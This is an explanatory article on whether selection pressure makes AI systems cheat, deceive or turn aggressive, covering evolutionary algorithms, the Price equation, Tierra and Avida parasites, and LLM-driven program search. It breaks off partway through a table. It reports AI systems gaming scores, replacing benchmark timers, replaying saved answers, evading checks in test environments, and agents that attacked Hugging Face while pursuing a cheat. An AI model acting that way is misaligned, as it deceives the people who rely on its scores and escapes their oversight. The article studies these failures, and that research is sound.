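# Does Selection Pressure Make AI Systems Harmful or Aggressive? Evidence from Evolutionary and Open-Ended AI

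## What is selection pressure in AI, and what counts as harmful behaviour?

Selection pressure is a term from evolutionary biology for how strongly a trait changes an organism's chance of surviving and leaving offspring. Computer scientists borrowed the idea decades ago to build programs. They generate many variants of a program, keep those that perform best, copy them with small changes and repeat. They have used this method to evolve controllers for simulated robots and programs that play video games. More recently, they have evolved prompts and programs with the help of large language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

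Natural evolution produced cooperation, but also parasites, mimics and predators. Some researchers expect selection among AI systems to produce their equivalents, while others think the comparison is misleading. There is a good deal of experimental evidence on the question, but it is easy to misread because a population of AI systems can become more harmful for reasons unrelated to selection.

### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

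*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) summarizes an evolutionary algorithm as a short loop. The algorithm creates a population of random individuals, scores each one with a fixed formula, uses the scores to choose parents, fills a new population with altered copies of those parents, and repeats from the scoring step.

An algorithm might start with fifty controllers for a simulated walking robot, each a list of a few hundred numbers. A simulator runs every controller for a minute and records how far the robot gets. The algorithm deletes the forty worst controllers, makes four copies of each of the ten survivors, and adds a little random noise to the numbers in every copy. Most of these changes make the controller worse, but a few copies get the robot farther than their parents did, and these become the next parents.

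"Fitness" here can mean either a variant's score or the number of copies it leaves. In the robot example, the score determines the number of copies, so the double meaning causes no confusion. In systems without a score, "fitness" means only the number of copies.

In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), the differences must pass from parents to offspring (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). In AI, heredity is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose a company shuts down its worst-performing agents every week and replaces them with fresh installations of the same default agent. Bad performers face pressure and are filtered out, but the agents don't evolve, because the replacements inherit nothing from the survivors. The agents installed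 after a year are no better than those installed in the first week.

What would satisfy the conditions in a modern agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as a browser? Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that assessors look for these properties:

- the system can start new instances of itself without a person
- prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters (small add-ons to a trained model) persist from one instance to the next
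- something alters them, for example rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- rewards, benchmarks, market performance or evasion of shutdown favour some versions over others
- the system can reach its surroundings, through cloud resources or a command line, for instance

Their list is stricter than Lewontin's about autonomy, since Lewontin's conditions hold just as well when a person does the copying.

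### Prompts and programs as genomes

The mutation operator is the part of the loop that introduces changes into copies. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) describes classical mutation and recombination as shuffling symbols without regard to what the genome means. A language model can replace this blind step when it can read and write the genome. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems for mathematical and algorithmic discovery, put several high-scoring programs into the model's input and request a new one. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt instruct the model to combine two prompts into one.

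*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a very clear case, an experiment designed to meet Lewontin's conditions. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task. The agents earned and lost a simulated currency, and any that went bankrupt dropped out. To replace each one, the experimenters picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and gave its prompt to the same language model with an instruction that began "Rewrite the following system prompt with variation". The underlying model never changed, so new agents inherited only the prompt, which was about a paragraph long.

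### Breeders, ecosystems and training

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two scenarios by how much control humans have over this loop. In the "breeder" scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, so a variant spreads because it meets somebody's criterion. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes, so whatever copies itself and persists spreads, whether or not anybody wanted it. There is dispute over which scenario describes AI in the world, now or soon.

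Some laboratory experiments combine features of natural selection and breeding. Schmidgall and Hays also built self-replicators, which were small neural networks on a row of cells. At every time step, each network had some chance of placing a mutated copy in a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. No score decided which networks reproduced. Networks that lasted longer left more copies, which Schmidgall and Hays call natural selection. However, the researchers wrote the rule for when a network died, which in one task was when a balancing pole fell over. The market of Pilgrim and colleagues is closer to breeding because the experimenters set the payment rule and did the copying, although no agent received a stated goal beyond its arithmetic.

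Most current AI systems got their abilities through gradient descent instead. A training program computes how a tiny change in each of a network's internal numbers would alter its error, then adjusts them all to reduce that error. In reinforcement learning, the network makes many attempts at a task, and the update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In a sense, behaviours compete to become more likely within one system, but no system is eliminated or copied.

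The two processes are similar enough that theorists have tried to describe both with the same mathematics. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* mentions such proposals for operant learning, in which an animal learns to repeat behaviour that earned it a reward. Some authors also use one term for both. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "selection pressures" among seven risk factors and includes parts of training under that heading. The narrower use, which excludes training, works better for interpreting experiments because the two processes call for different explanations. If an agent lies because training rewarded lying, it had the habit before any population existed. The two processes can also be combined, as when a laboratory trains several models and builds the next from the best.

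Neither breeding nor training has to aim at one fixed goal. Open-ended search, for instance, is meant to keep turning up new behaviours.

### Four kinds of harm

"Harmful" covers behaviours with different victims, and an experiment that finds one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

Gaming the measure means scoring well without doing what the score was supposed to reward. It usually harms whoever chose the score. Schmidgall and Hays let their self-replicators play the video game Space Invaders, in which a player wins by shooting every alien, but only survival counted towards reproduction. The game ends when the last alien dies, so the evolved player destroyed all the aliens except one and then kept dodging its fire. This was a good way to survive, but it did not produce a player that wins.

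Functional deception is behaviour that succeeds because it misleads another party. An agent deceives in this sense if it wins a contract by overstating its skill, since it would have lost with an accurate description. An arithmetic error that gains the agent nothing does not count.

Aggression is behaviour that gains by damaging or disabling a rival, rather than by beating it on quality. An early example is Darwin, a game written at Bell Labs in 1961 in which computer programs competed by trying to stop one another from running. Selection does not always increase aggression, even in a fighting game. In one of Schmidgall and Hays's boxing tasks, a boxer "died" if its opponent pulled ahead on points, and the match ended early if either side reached 100. Boxers that hit hard did well at first. More reserved boxers then displaced them by scoring only when they had to and letting the match continue,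 because a quick victory also shortened the winner's life. Since boxing games reward punching by design, this result is better evidence of how sensitive selection is to the exact rule than it is evidence about violence.

The last kind of harmful behaviour is destroying what others depend on, which can happen without targeting a rival. A program that fills a shared memory with its own copies ruins it for everyone, possibly including its own descendants. Müller and colleagues argue that shared resources alone are enough to create this risk. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later" divert resources that humans need. This prediction about ecosystem selection has not yet been tested.

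None of these definitions mentions intent. The same summary gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence. In the simulated market, Pilgrim and colleagues never told the AI agents the payment rule, gave them no feedback and left them no memory between rounds. No agent could therefore scheme to exploit the market, but the population still adapted to it.

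### Selection, copying bias and the Price equation

George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory in London around 1970, found a way to split any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, measured for each parent, z̄ is its average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. The number of copies a parent leaves is w, and w̄ is its average over all parents. Δz without the bar is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its copies. E is an average over parents. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies than average, and negative when they leave fewer.

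The derivation starts with the offspring average, which weights each parent by its number of copies and so equals E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Splitting the bracket gives E(wz)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ turns the first term into E(wz)/w̄ − z̄, which equals Cov(w, z)/w̄ because the covariance is defined as E(wz) − w̄z̄. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, measures fitness relative to the average, so w̄ equals 1 and drops out of the formula. He calls the covariance term "selection" and the remaining term "transmission".

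In a hypothetical population of ten agents, three deceive. If z is 1 for a deceptive agent and 0 for an honest one, the mean z̄ is 0.3. Each deceptive agent leaves two copies, and the seven honest agents leave four copies in total.

| | Parents | Copies | Deceptive copies if copying is faithful | Deceptive copies if one in ten honest copies turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agents | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
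| Honest agents | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 on average |
| Deceptive share | 0.30 | | 0.60 | 0.64 |

There are ten copies from ten parents, so w̄ = 1. The average of w times z is 6/10, and the covariance is 0.6 − (1 × 0.3) = 0.3. With faithful copying, Δz is zero, and selection accounts for the whole rise in average z from 0.3 to 0.6. If one in ten honest copies turns deceptive during copying, the transmission term adds 4 × 0.1/10 = 0.04. This extra 0.04 is copying bias, which is change that comes from how copies are made rather than from selection.

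Selection can also be written as a slope multiplied by the variance of the trait, a form that Gardner traces to Price. The slope is how many more copies a deceptive agent leaves than an honest one, here 2 − 4/7, or about 1.43, and it is a natural measure of selection pressure. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the product is again 0.3. In a population with no deceptive agents the variance is zero, so even a large reward for deceit has no effect until copying produces a deceptive agent.

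Price's formula is an identity that holds for any population, and it predicts nothing. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to know exactly that. The formula is useful in AI experiments because it shows that a rise in deception can come from two sources within each generation.

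### What a neutral control can show

The effect of a small copying bias accumulates if nothing opposes it. If one in ten copies of honest agents turns out deceptive, deceptive agents always produce deceptive copies, and every agent leaves one copy on average regardless of its conduct, the expected deceptive share rises from 30 to about 76 per cent in ten generations without any selection. An experimenter who recorded only the start and the end would probably conclude, wrongly, that selection had favoured deception.

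The remedy is a neutral control, which repeats the experiment with the same copying and mutation operator but chooses survivors at random. In the example, one neutral generation would on average move the share from 0.30 to 0.37. The bias is 0.07 rather than 0.04 because honest agents leave seven copies instead of four, so more honest copies can turn dishonest. Subtracting the control from the selected population gives 0.27 for selection, slightly below the 0.3 from Price's covariance. Both figures are legitimate, and *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version of Price's equation that divides the same total into 0.27 and 0.07.

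Chance can also change the share of deceptive agents. If each of ten new agents draws its parent at random, that share typically rises or falls by about 0.14 in a single generation, so one neutral run is weak evidence and experimenters need several.

A no-selection control matters more when language models do the rewriting, because their changes tend in particular directions. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. The study then counted distinct program structures, ignoring details such as whether an instruction read "left" or "right". In the main test, the median chain visited about 10 structures, compared with about 143 for classical random mutation from the same starting programs. The number depended heavily on the prompt. Asking for "exploratory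 modifications" led to about 140 structures, while asking for "a small mutation" led to fewer than two. Some models, especially those with a reasoning mode switched on, kept exploring. The result shows that a language model cannot be treated as a neutral source of variation. It does not show a drift towards harm, because the programs belonged to a tiny artificial language and the study did not examine behaviour.

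In one version of the simulated market, wrong answers cost agents money, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In a neutral control, which removed two agents per round at random, accuracy also rose, from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise in the control was not statistically significant across ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out some bias in the rewriting. If that bias is real, it could account for up to half of the apparent effect of selection. This may be an overestimate, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round and so did far less rewriting than the control. The difference between 94 and 67 per cent was significant, so selection did contribute.

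A second version of the market charged agents for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, but not for wrong answers. Output fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, even though the payment rule did not penalise accuracy. In every version of the experiment, agents that wrote out their working got more answers right, so selection for brevity also lowered accuracy. Accuracy was a correlated trait, meaning that it changed because it was linked to another trait under selection. A harmful trait could spread the same way without giving any advantage itself, and a covariance alone would not distinguish it from a trait that was selected directly.

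The worked example began with a share of 0.3, and Price's equation takes that initial share as given. Agents built on language models start with habits instilled by training, so if they mislead one another in the first round, selection did not cause it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry proposes training as the source of deception in AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that deception gives a system leverage over people however it arose. They may be right about the danger, but their answer leaves open what selection does. When one model serves as both agent and mutation operator, as in the market experiment, the habits from training can affect both how the agents behave and how the model rewrites their prompts.

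So for each experiment, we need to know how the population behaved before any selection and whether, over repeated runs, it then changed more than a neutral control with similar turnover. If it did, we then need to ask whether the harmful trait itself led to the extra copies or was inherited alongside something else that did. If an experiment lacks the control, the type of mutation helps us judge how much this weakens the evidence. Random edits to code usually break things, so copying bias is unlikely to explain a complicated and effective attack that evolves under random mutation. But random damage can remove a delicate behaviour without any help from selection. When a language model does the rewriting, copying bias could explain a change in either direction.

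## Do systems selected for a score learn to cheat?

Evolutionary algorithms often produce programs that score well without doing what the researchers wanted. For a long time, researchers mostly shared these stories in conversation. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked on mailing lists for first-hand accounts of surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Some describe genuine successes or parallels with biology, but many describe gaming the measure, which AI researchers also call reward hacking. "Cheating" is a convenient word for this, although the programs in the early experiments could not know they were breaking a rule.

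### Falling creatures, a missing file and a crashed opponent

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks moved the joints. He hoped to see limbs or snake-like motions, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, because falling from a height gave them speed. Some added a somersault to travel farther. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

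GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. In one experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched a correct answer stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they still didn't work. One variant had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring function gave every variant full marks.

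This case is weaker evidence about selection than it seems. Since the other variants also got full marks, the one that deleted the files had no advantage over them. In Price's equation, the covariance between deleting files and leaving copies was about zero from then on. A change in the code happened to delete the files and a badly written test rewarded this, but selection had little chance to spread the change.

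Selection mattered more in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format allowed coordinates of almost any size. It evolved to open with a move extremely far away, because this won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. This is aggression by the definition given earlier, since the network gained by disabling its rival and not by playing well. The scoring did not reward attacks as such, but it counted an opponent's crash as a win.

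Closing one loophole often revealed another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first measured how high their centre of gravity got, which sometimes produced creatures that were just tall towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but they came from long poles with heavy heads, which kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. William Punch and a group of physicists had a similar experience when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, got a result that broke a different physical law, and ended the collaboration.

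These anecdotes show that cheating can arise in systems that start with no disposition to cheat. The creatures and networks had never learned from human text, and no language model rewrote them.

The collection cannot show how often cheating happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and chose the best ones, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. They believe the field's most common surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, but they suggest a survey to measure how often surprises occur. On the other hand, many exploits never reach the literature, because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the rerun.

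A suspicious score also does not always mean the system cheated. In one anecdote, the makers of an evolved program for routing signals thought it had too few rules to be correct. They tested it on every possible case, expecting to find a bug, and it passed them all.

### When language models write the variants

The record since 2025 doesn't support much confidence that a language model's variants will serve the task's purpose as well as raise the score, even though the model can read a description of the task.

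In February 2025, Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary optimisation to write faster CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips and do much of the arithmetic in modern AI. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code, but outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana later admitted that its system had sometimes escaped the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluator, in a statement included in *Hackster*'s article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

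A bug in KernelBench, a popular benchmark for such kernels, shows how this type of exploit can work. The benchmark ran a trusted program, then the new kernel, and compared their results. *Kevin* (2025) explains that the new kernel could receive the same memory the trusted program had just used, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass. The fix was to run the new kernel first. Sakana's system may or may not have exploited this same flaw.

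Sakana's researchers returned to the problem that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They reported that existing kernel benchmarks had exploitable loopholes and introduced a stricter one. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), their examples include kernels that passed verification with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some contained ready-made outputs for the inputs the benchmark used.

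AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, has had the same problem in mathematics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested it on 67 problems. In the mode they used most, each program in the population is a search method. It has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and it receives the score of the best object it finds.

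Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Some flaws came from approximating a global condition with a discrete one. For example, a problem might require a function that never drops below zero. A computer can't test infinitely many points, so the verifier might test a thousand. A function that dips below zero between those points would pass, and if the dips improve the score, selection favours them. Other flaws came from using cheap language models within a problem's set-up, because their answers were unreliable.

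Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems and equalled them on 36. In at least one case, two other AI systems turned its construction into a proof that a computer could check line by line. Such a proof covers every case, so it is much harder to game than a test on selected points. This conversion only worked when the proof was simple enough.

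### How often it happens

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, re-examined 600 runs in which a language model, GPT-5 mini, wrote the variants. The runs covered three evolutionary methods and five tasks, with 40 runs for each combination and 200 proposed programs per run. For three of the five tasks, the scorer accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

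The worst result came from a task in which programs had to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The best evolved program scheduled only three, which let it score about five times as high as the baseline, in which the same model wrote thousands of programs independently from the task description. When Oved and colleagues credited only programs that scheduled all 300 and gave both methods the same computing budget, evolution's advantage fell to 2 per cent.

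These runs also show how selection spreads an exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates scored at that level. An evolutionary search needs to find a loophole only once because it creates the next programs by editing the winner, whereas a model that writes every program from scratch has to find the loophole again each time.

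The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for graphics-chip programs, rejected 589 kernels written by AI agents, or 14.5 per cent of all submissions.

| What the kernel did | Kernels | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers, then converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced the functions that measured its running time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moved work to a stream of operations that the timer did not record | 100 | 2.5% |
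| Saved the right answer during the correctness check and replayed it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% |

Lowering precision is the most common exploit and also the mildest, since it is a normal engineering choice where the rules allow it. Replacing the timer is much harder to excuse. It is unclear whether any of these kernels came from a bred population, so the 14.5 per cent is better evidence of what agents do when asked for speed than of how selection changes them. It still suggests that an evolutionary search built on such agents would have many exploits to select from.

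Training can find the same loopholes. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's kernels on KernelBench, and the model learned to exploit a flaw in the timer by moving work to streams that the timer did not record.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against averaging such figures into a general rate of cheating, because the term covers different mechanisms, such as tampering with the scorer and neglecting a quality that nobody measures. The second occurred in the simulated market, where agents lost accuracy because only their token use had a price. The survey also cites a test of reward hacking with tools, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the task in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. This suggests that training for reward can raise a model's disposition to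 cheat before any breeding begins, although the evidence is a single pair of models on a single test.

### Does cheating lead to worse behaviour?

A creature that falls over to gain speed has no broader dispositions that the habit could make worse. The same is largely true of the programs that AlphaEvolve writes. An exploit can spread through the population of programs, but it does not change the language model that wrote them.

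Training is different because an update that makes a successful cheat more likely changes the same network that will later do other work. Researchers call bad behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow conduct a model learned in training "emergent misalignment". Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) links this spread to cheating during production reinforcement learning. *School of Reward Hacks*, by another group, reports that learning to cheat on harmless tasks also generalises to misaligned behaviour.

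One proposed remedy is "inoculation prompting", in which developers explicitly instruct the model to misbehave during training so that it will behave better later, without the instruction. This may work because the model learns to follow an unusual request rather than to cheat on its own initiative. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model might then pass the usual tests but still misbehave when the situation resembles its training in some way. Good test results after such a remedy are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than they appear.

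A single system can also combine breeding and training. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) mentions earlier work that alternates between evolving algorithms and using reinforcement learning to improve the model that writes them. If an exploit won in such a system, the next round of training could reward the model for writing it. The model could develop a habit of cheating this way, but this is an inference from how the two processes work, not an experimental result.

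In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of the attack for the evaluation organisation METR. According to Greenblatt (2026), the attack grew out of the agents' attempts to make the test's scorer accept cheats. OpenAI had trained these agents rather than bred them, so the incident is evidence about the pursuit of a score but not about selection over generations.

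### What makes cheating more likely

Whether selection leads to cheating depends heavily on how exploitable the score is. Oved and colleagues studied five tasks, including two geometry problems whose scorers validated the output. These two served as controls for the tasks with loopholes. Evolution did best on one of them, the Heilbronn triangle problem, where it beat independent sampling by 23 to 28 per cent at equal cost. So strong selection does not have to produce cheating when real improvements are available and the score reflects them.

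Sometimes the missing check is simple. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for deciding which parts of a text a language model should keep in its working memory. Each rule was supposed to keep a fixed number of items, but the evaluator didn't check this, and evolution exploited the gap. The researchers added the check and corrected the programs. The search software also failed to enforce a limit on which parts of the code the model writing the programs could edit, and its default prompt never mentioned the limit, so it is hard to call that model dishonest for breaking it.

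A search that tries more programs is more likely to find a rare exploit. Suppose one proposed program in 10,000 contains an exploit and the proposals are independent. A run of 200 proposals then has about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one. Across 40 runs, or 8,000 proposals, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^8000, or about 55 per cent. If the researchers keep only the highest-scoring program from all the runs, a single exploit that outscores the legitimate programs is enough to determine the result. The search method also matters. On the scheduling task, all 40 winners from one of the three evolutionary methods scheduled every transaction.

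More capable models may also find more loopholes. Ishibashi and colleagues observed this in coding agents that were packing circles into a square, and describe GPT-5.2 as more prone to such exploits. Their main experiments used two OpenAI models, so this early result does not establish a trend. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models.

Oved and colleagues also used circle packing, their other geometry problem, as a control. The results may have differed because of the access each system had, since a check is much weaker when the system being checked can change it. Ishibashi and colleagues gave each agent a working copy of the whole project, including the evaluation code, and let it run commands and edit files. In Oved and colleagues' study, the model only proposed programs. The models and scorers may have differed too, so the comparison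 can't show that access was the cause, but it is consistent with GenProg deleting files and kernels replacing their own timers.

Even being able to read or call the scorer can be enough for a program to cheat. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a program for planning cloud data transfers that searched the running software for the evaluation functions, used them to test several answers, and returned the best one. The researchers had noticed that genuine solutions never scored much above 0.01, so they discarded everything above 0.015. This was a practical fix, but it would also discard a genuine breakthrough that scored above the cutoff and keep any cheat that scored below it.

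Ishibashi and colleagues instead had a separate agent read every new program and keep suspected exploits from becoming parents. This stops the exploits that the agent recognises from spreading. But because the agent now helps decide which programs reproduce, the exploits it tends to miss are the ones that get passed on. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which digital organisms evolved to play dead whenever they were in the test environment.

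## What evolves when programs copy themselves and no one sets a goal?

The cheating described so far always exploited a score that somebody had chosen. Programs that copy themselves can also evolve without a score. The best-known experiment of this kind is Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. It produced parasites, and some people now use such results to forecast how deployed AI will evolve. Whether the results support those forecasts depends partly on how far each system's rules made exploitation possible.

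### How Tierra works

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, set aside a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions and put a single program in it. This "ancestor", which he had written by hand, was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. It located its beginning and end in memory, subtracted the addresses to get its length, reserved a free block of that length, and copied its instructions into the block one at a time. The copy then received its own simulated processor and began copying itself.

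Programs in Tierra needed memory and processor time, both of which were limited. The system gave each program short, repeated turns on the processor. When memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper started deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. The system flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and it also flipped bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate. Tierra therefore had variation, heredity and differential reproduction without anyone having defined what made a program good.

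Two other rules mattered. First, a program could read and run any program's instructions, but it could write only in its own memory and in the block it had reserved for its copy, so it could not overwrite another living program. Second, to jump to another part of its code, a program searched the surrounding memory for a pattern of marker instructions instead of using a numerical address. It took the nearest match, even if that match was inside another program.

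### Parasites and the programs that exploited them

The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with the pattern 1110. Flipping one bit turns the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation reads the start of its copying routine as its own end and calculates its length as 45 instructions. Its offspring contain only the first 45 instructions and have no copying routine.

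These short programs cannot reproduce alone, but Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that they can find a copying routine in a neighbour's code, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. The short program then runs the neighbour's routine on its own address and length, which produces another short program. Ray called the short program a parasite and the neighbour its host.

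The ancestor has 400 bits, five per instruction, and flipping one particular bit can produce a parasite. At the usual error rates, that bit should flip once in every 5,000 to 12,500 copies. Each copy takes about 813 steps of processor time, so by this rough calculation the mutation should appear after some 4 to 10 million steps. Ray reports that parasites typically emerged within the first few million steps, and other mutations probably produced them too.

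Ray notes that the parasite harms its host only indirectly, by outcompeting it for space. By the definition given earlier, this is not aggression, although the parasite does take advantage of the host's code.

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed one parasite between two resistant programs, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas the same parasite and the original ancestor coexisted indefinitely. According to a description archived by the arts festival Ars Electronica, the resistant host's code did not retain the information about size and location that a parasite needed for its next copy. The host lost this information too, so it had to measure itself again before every copy, which used processor time.

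Later, a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could live alongside the resistant hosts. Ray tested fourteen other programs of the same length, and none could. According to *immunity*, a page on his website, the advantage kept shifting between hosts and parasites as each overcame the other's latest change.

Another group of hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, gained from being parasitised. One was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine continued into other code instead of returning control to the parasite. That code loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. This does count as aggression, because the hyper-parasite gained by disabling a rival. It also fits the definition of functional deception, because the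 captured processor had false information about what to copy.

The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a community of close relatives. Cooperation then evolved among programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. At one point in its cycle, such a program jumped to a marker at the end of a program instead of the beginning. If a similar neighbour lay just before it in memory, the jump landed at the end of that neighbour and execution continued into the program's own first instruction. Ray thinks cooperation spread because it let programs be 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor. Eventually, cheaters of 27 instructions settled between the cooperators and took control of the processor as it passed from one to the next. The whole sequence took about a billion steps.

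Selection convincingly explains much of this. Ray's mixing tests compared how the same parasite did alongside different programs. According to *Ecology*, another page on his website, he set the mutation rate to zero when he studied how the programs interacted, so a parasite in those tests could not stay common merely because copying errors kept creating new ones.

### Parasites that researchers supplied

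The organisms that played dead evolved in Avida, a later system of self-copying programs. Its programs get extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria added parasites to Avida in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*. According to a 2023 review by Spirov, *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites*, the researchers set the share of processor time that a parasite takes from its host, and a parasite can infect a new host only if it performs at least one of the same logical operations as that host.

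In experiments published in 2014, hosts with parasites evolved to perform considerably more complex logical functions than hosts without them. They also became better at evolving further. Unlike most of the Tierra findings, these results come from a controlled comparison. According to Spirov, it is not entirely clear how the parasites had this effect. The infection rule offers one possible explanation. A host that replaces a common task with an unusual one escapes every parasite that cannot perform the unusual task, and unusual tasks tend to be harder. Zaman (2014), in *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems*, also found that the contest led to many types of host and parasite instead of a single winner.

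The Avida experiments provide evidence about what exploitation does to a population, but not that it arises by itself, because the researchers built the theft into the system.

### Self-copying code from random programs

Tierra and Avida both started with a self-copying program that a person had written. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one would appear without help. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated them as programs in a tiny language called BFF, in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them and ran the result as one program, which could alter either half. It then split the halves apart. The experiment had no score, no births and no deaths.

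In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, the population changed abruptly within 16,000 rounds because a string appeared that copied itself over whatever it was joined to, and its descendants took over. Self-copying programs also arose in variants of the language Forth and in the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. The Z80 programs were only 16 bytes long, but they suggest that Ray was too pessimistic in suspecting that the languages of real machines might be too brittle to support much evolution, because almost any change breaks a program. Several kinds of self-copying program coexisted on the Z80, some in what looked like symbiosis, until others that copied whole blocks of memory displaced them.

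Self-copying programs did not emerge in every language. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write by hand in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by accident. They then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but no self-copier arose there either. Yet when they inserted a handwritten one into either version, it often took over.

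The 2024 study concluded that self-copying arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, and that random mutation played a minor part. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on that study, disagree in *BFF*. They built a detector that identifies a self-copying program as soon as it appears, whereas the earlier study could detect such programs only once they had taken over. They then counted how many programs each method had to produce before the first self-copier appeared.

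| How the programs were produced | Programs tested before the first self-copier (average) |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
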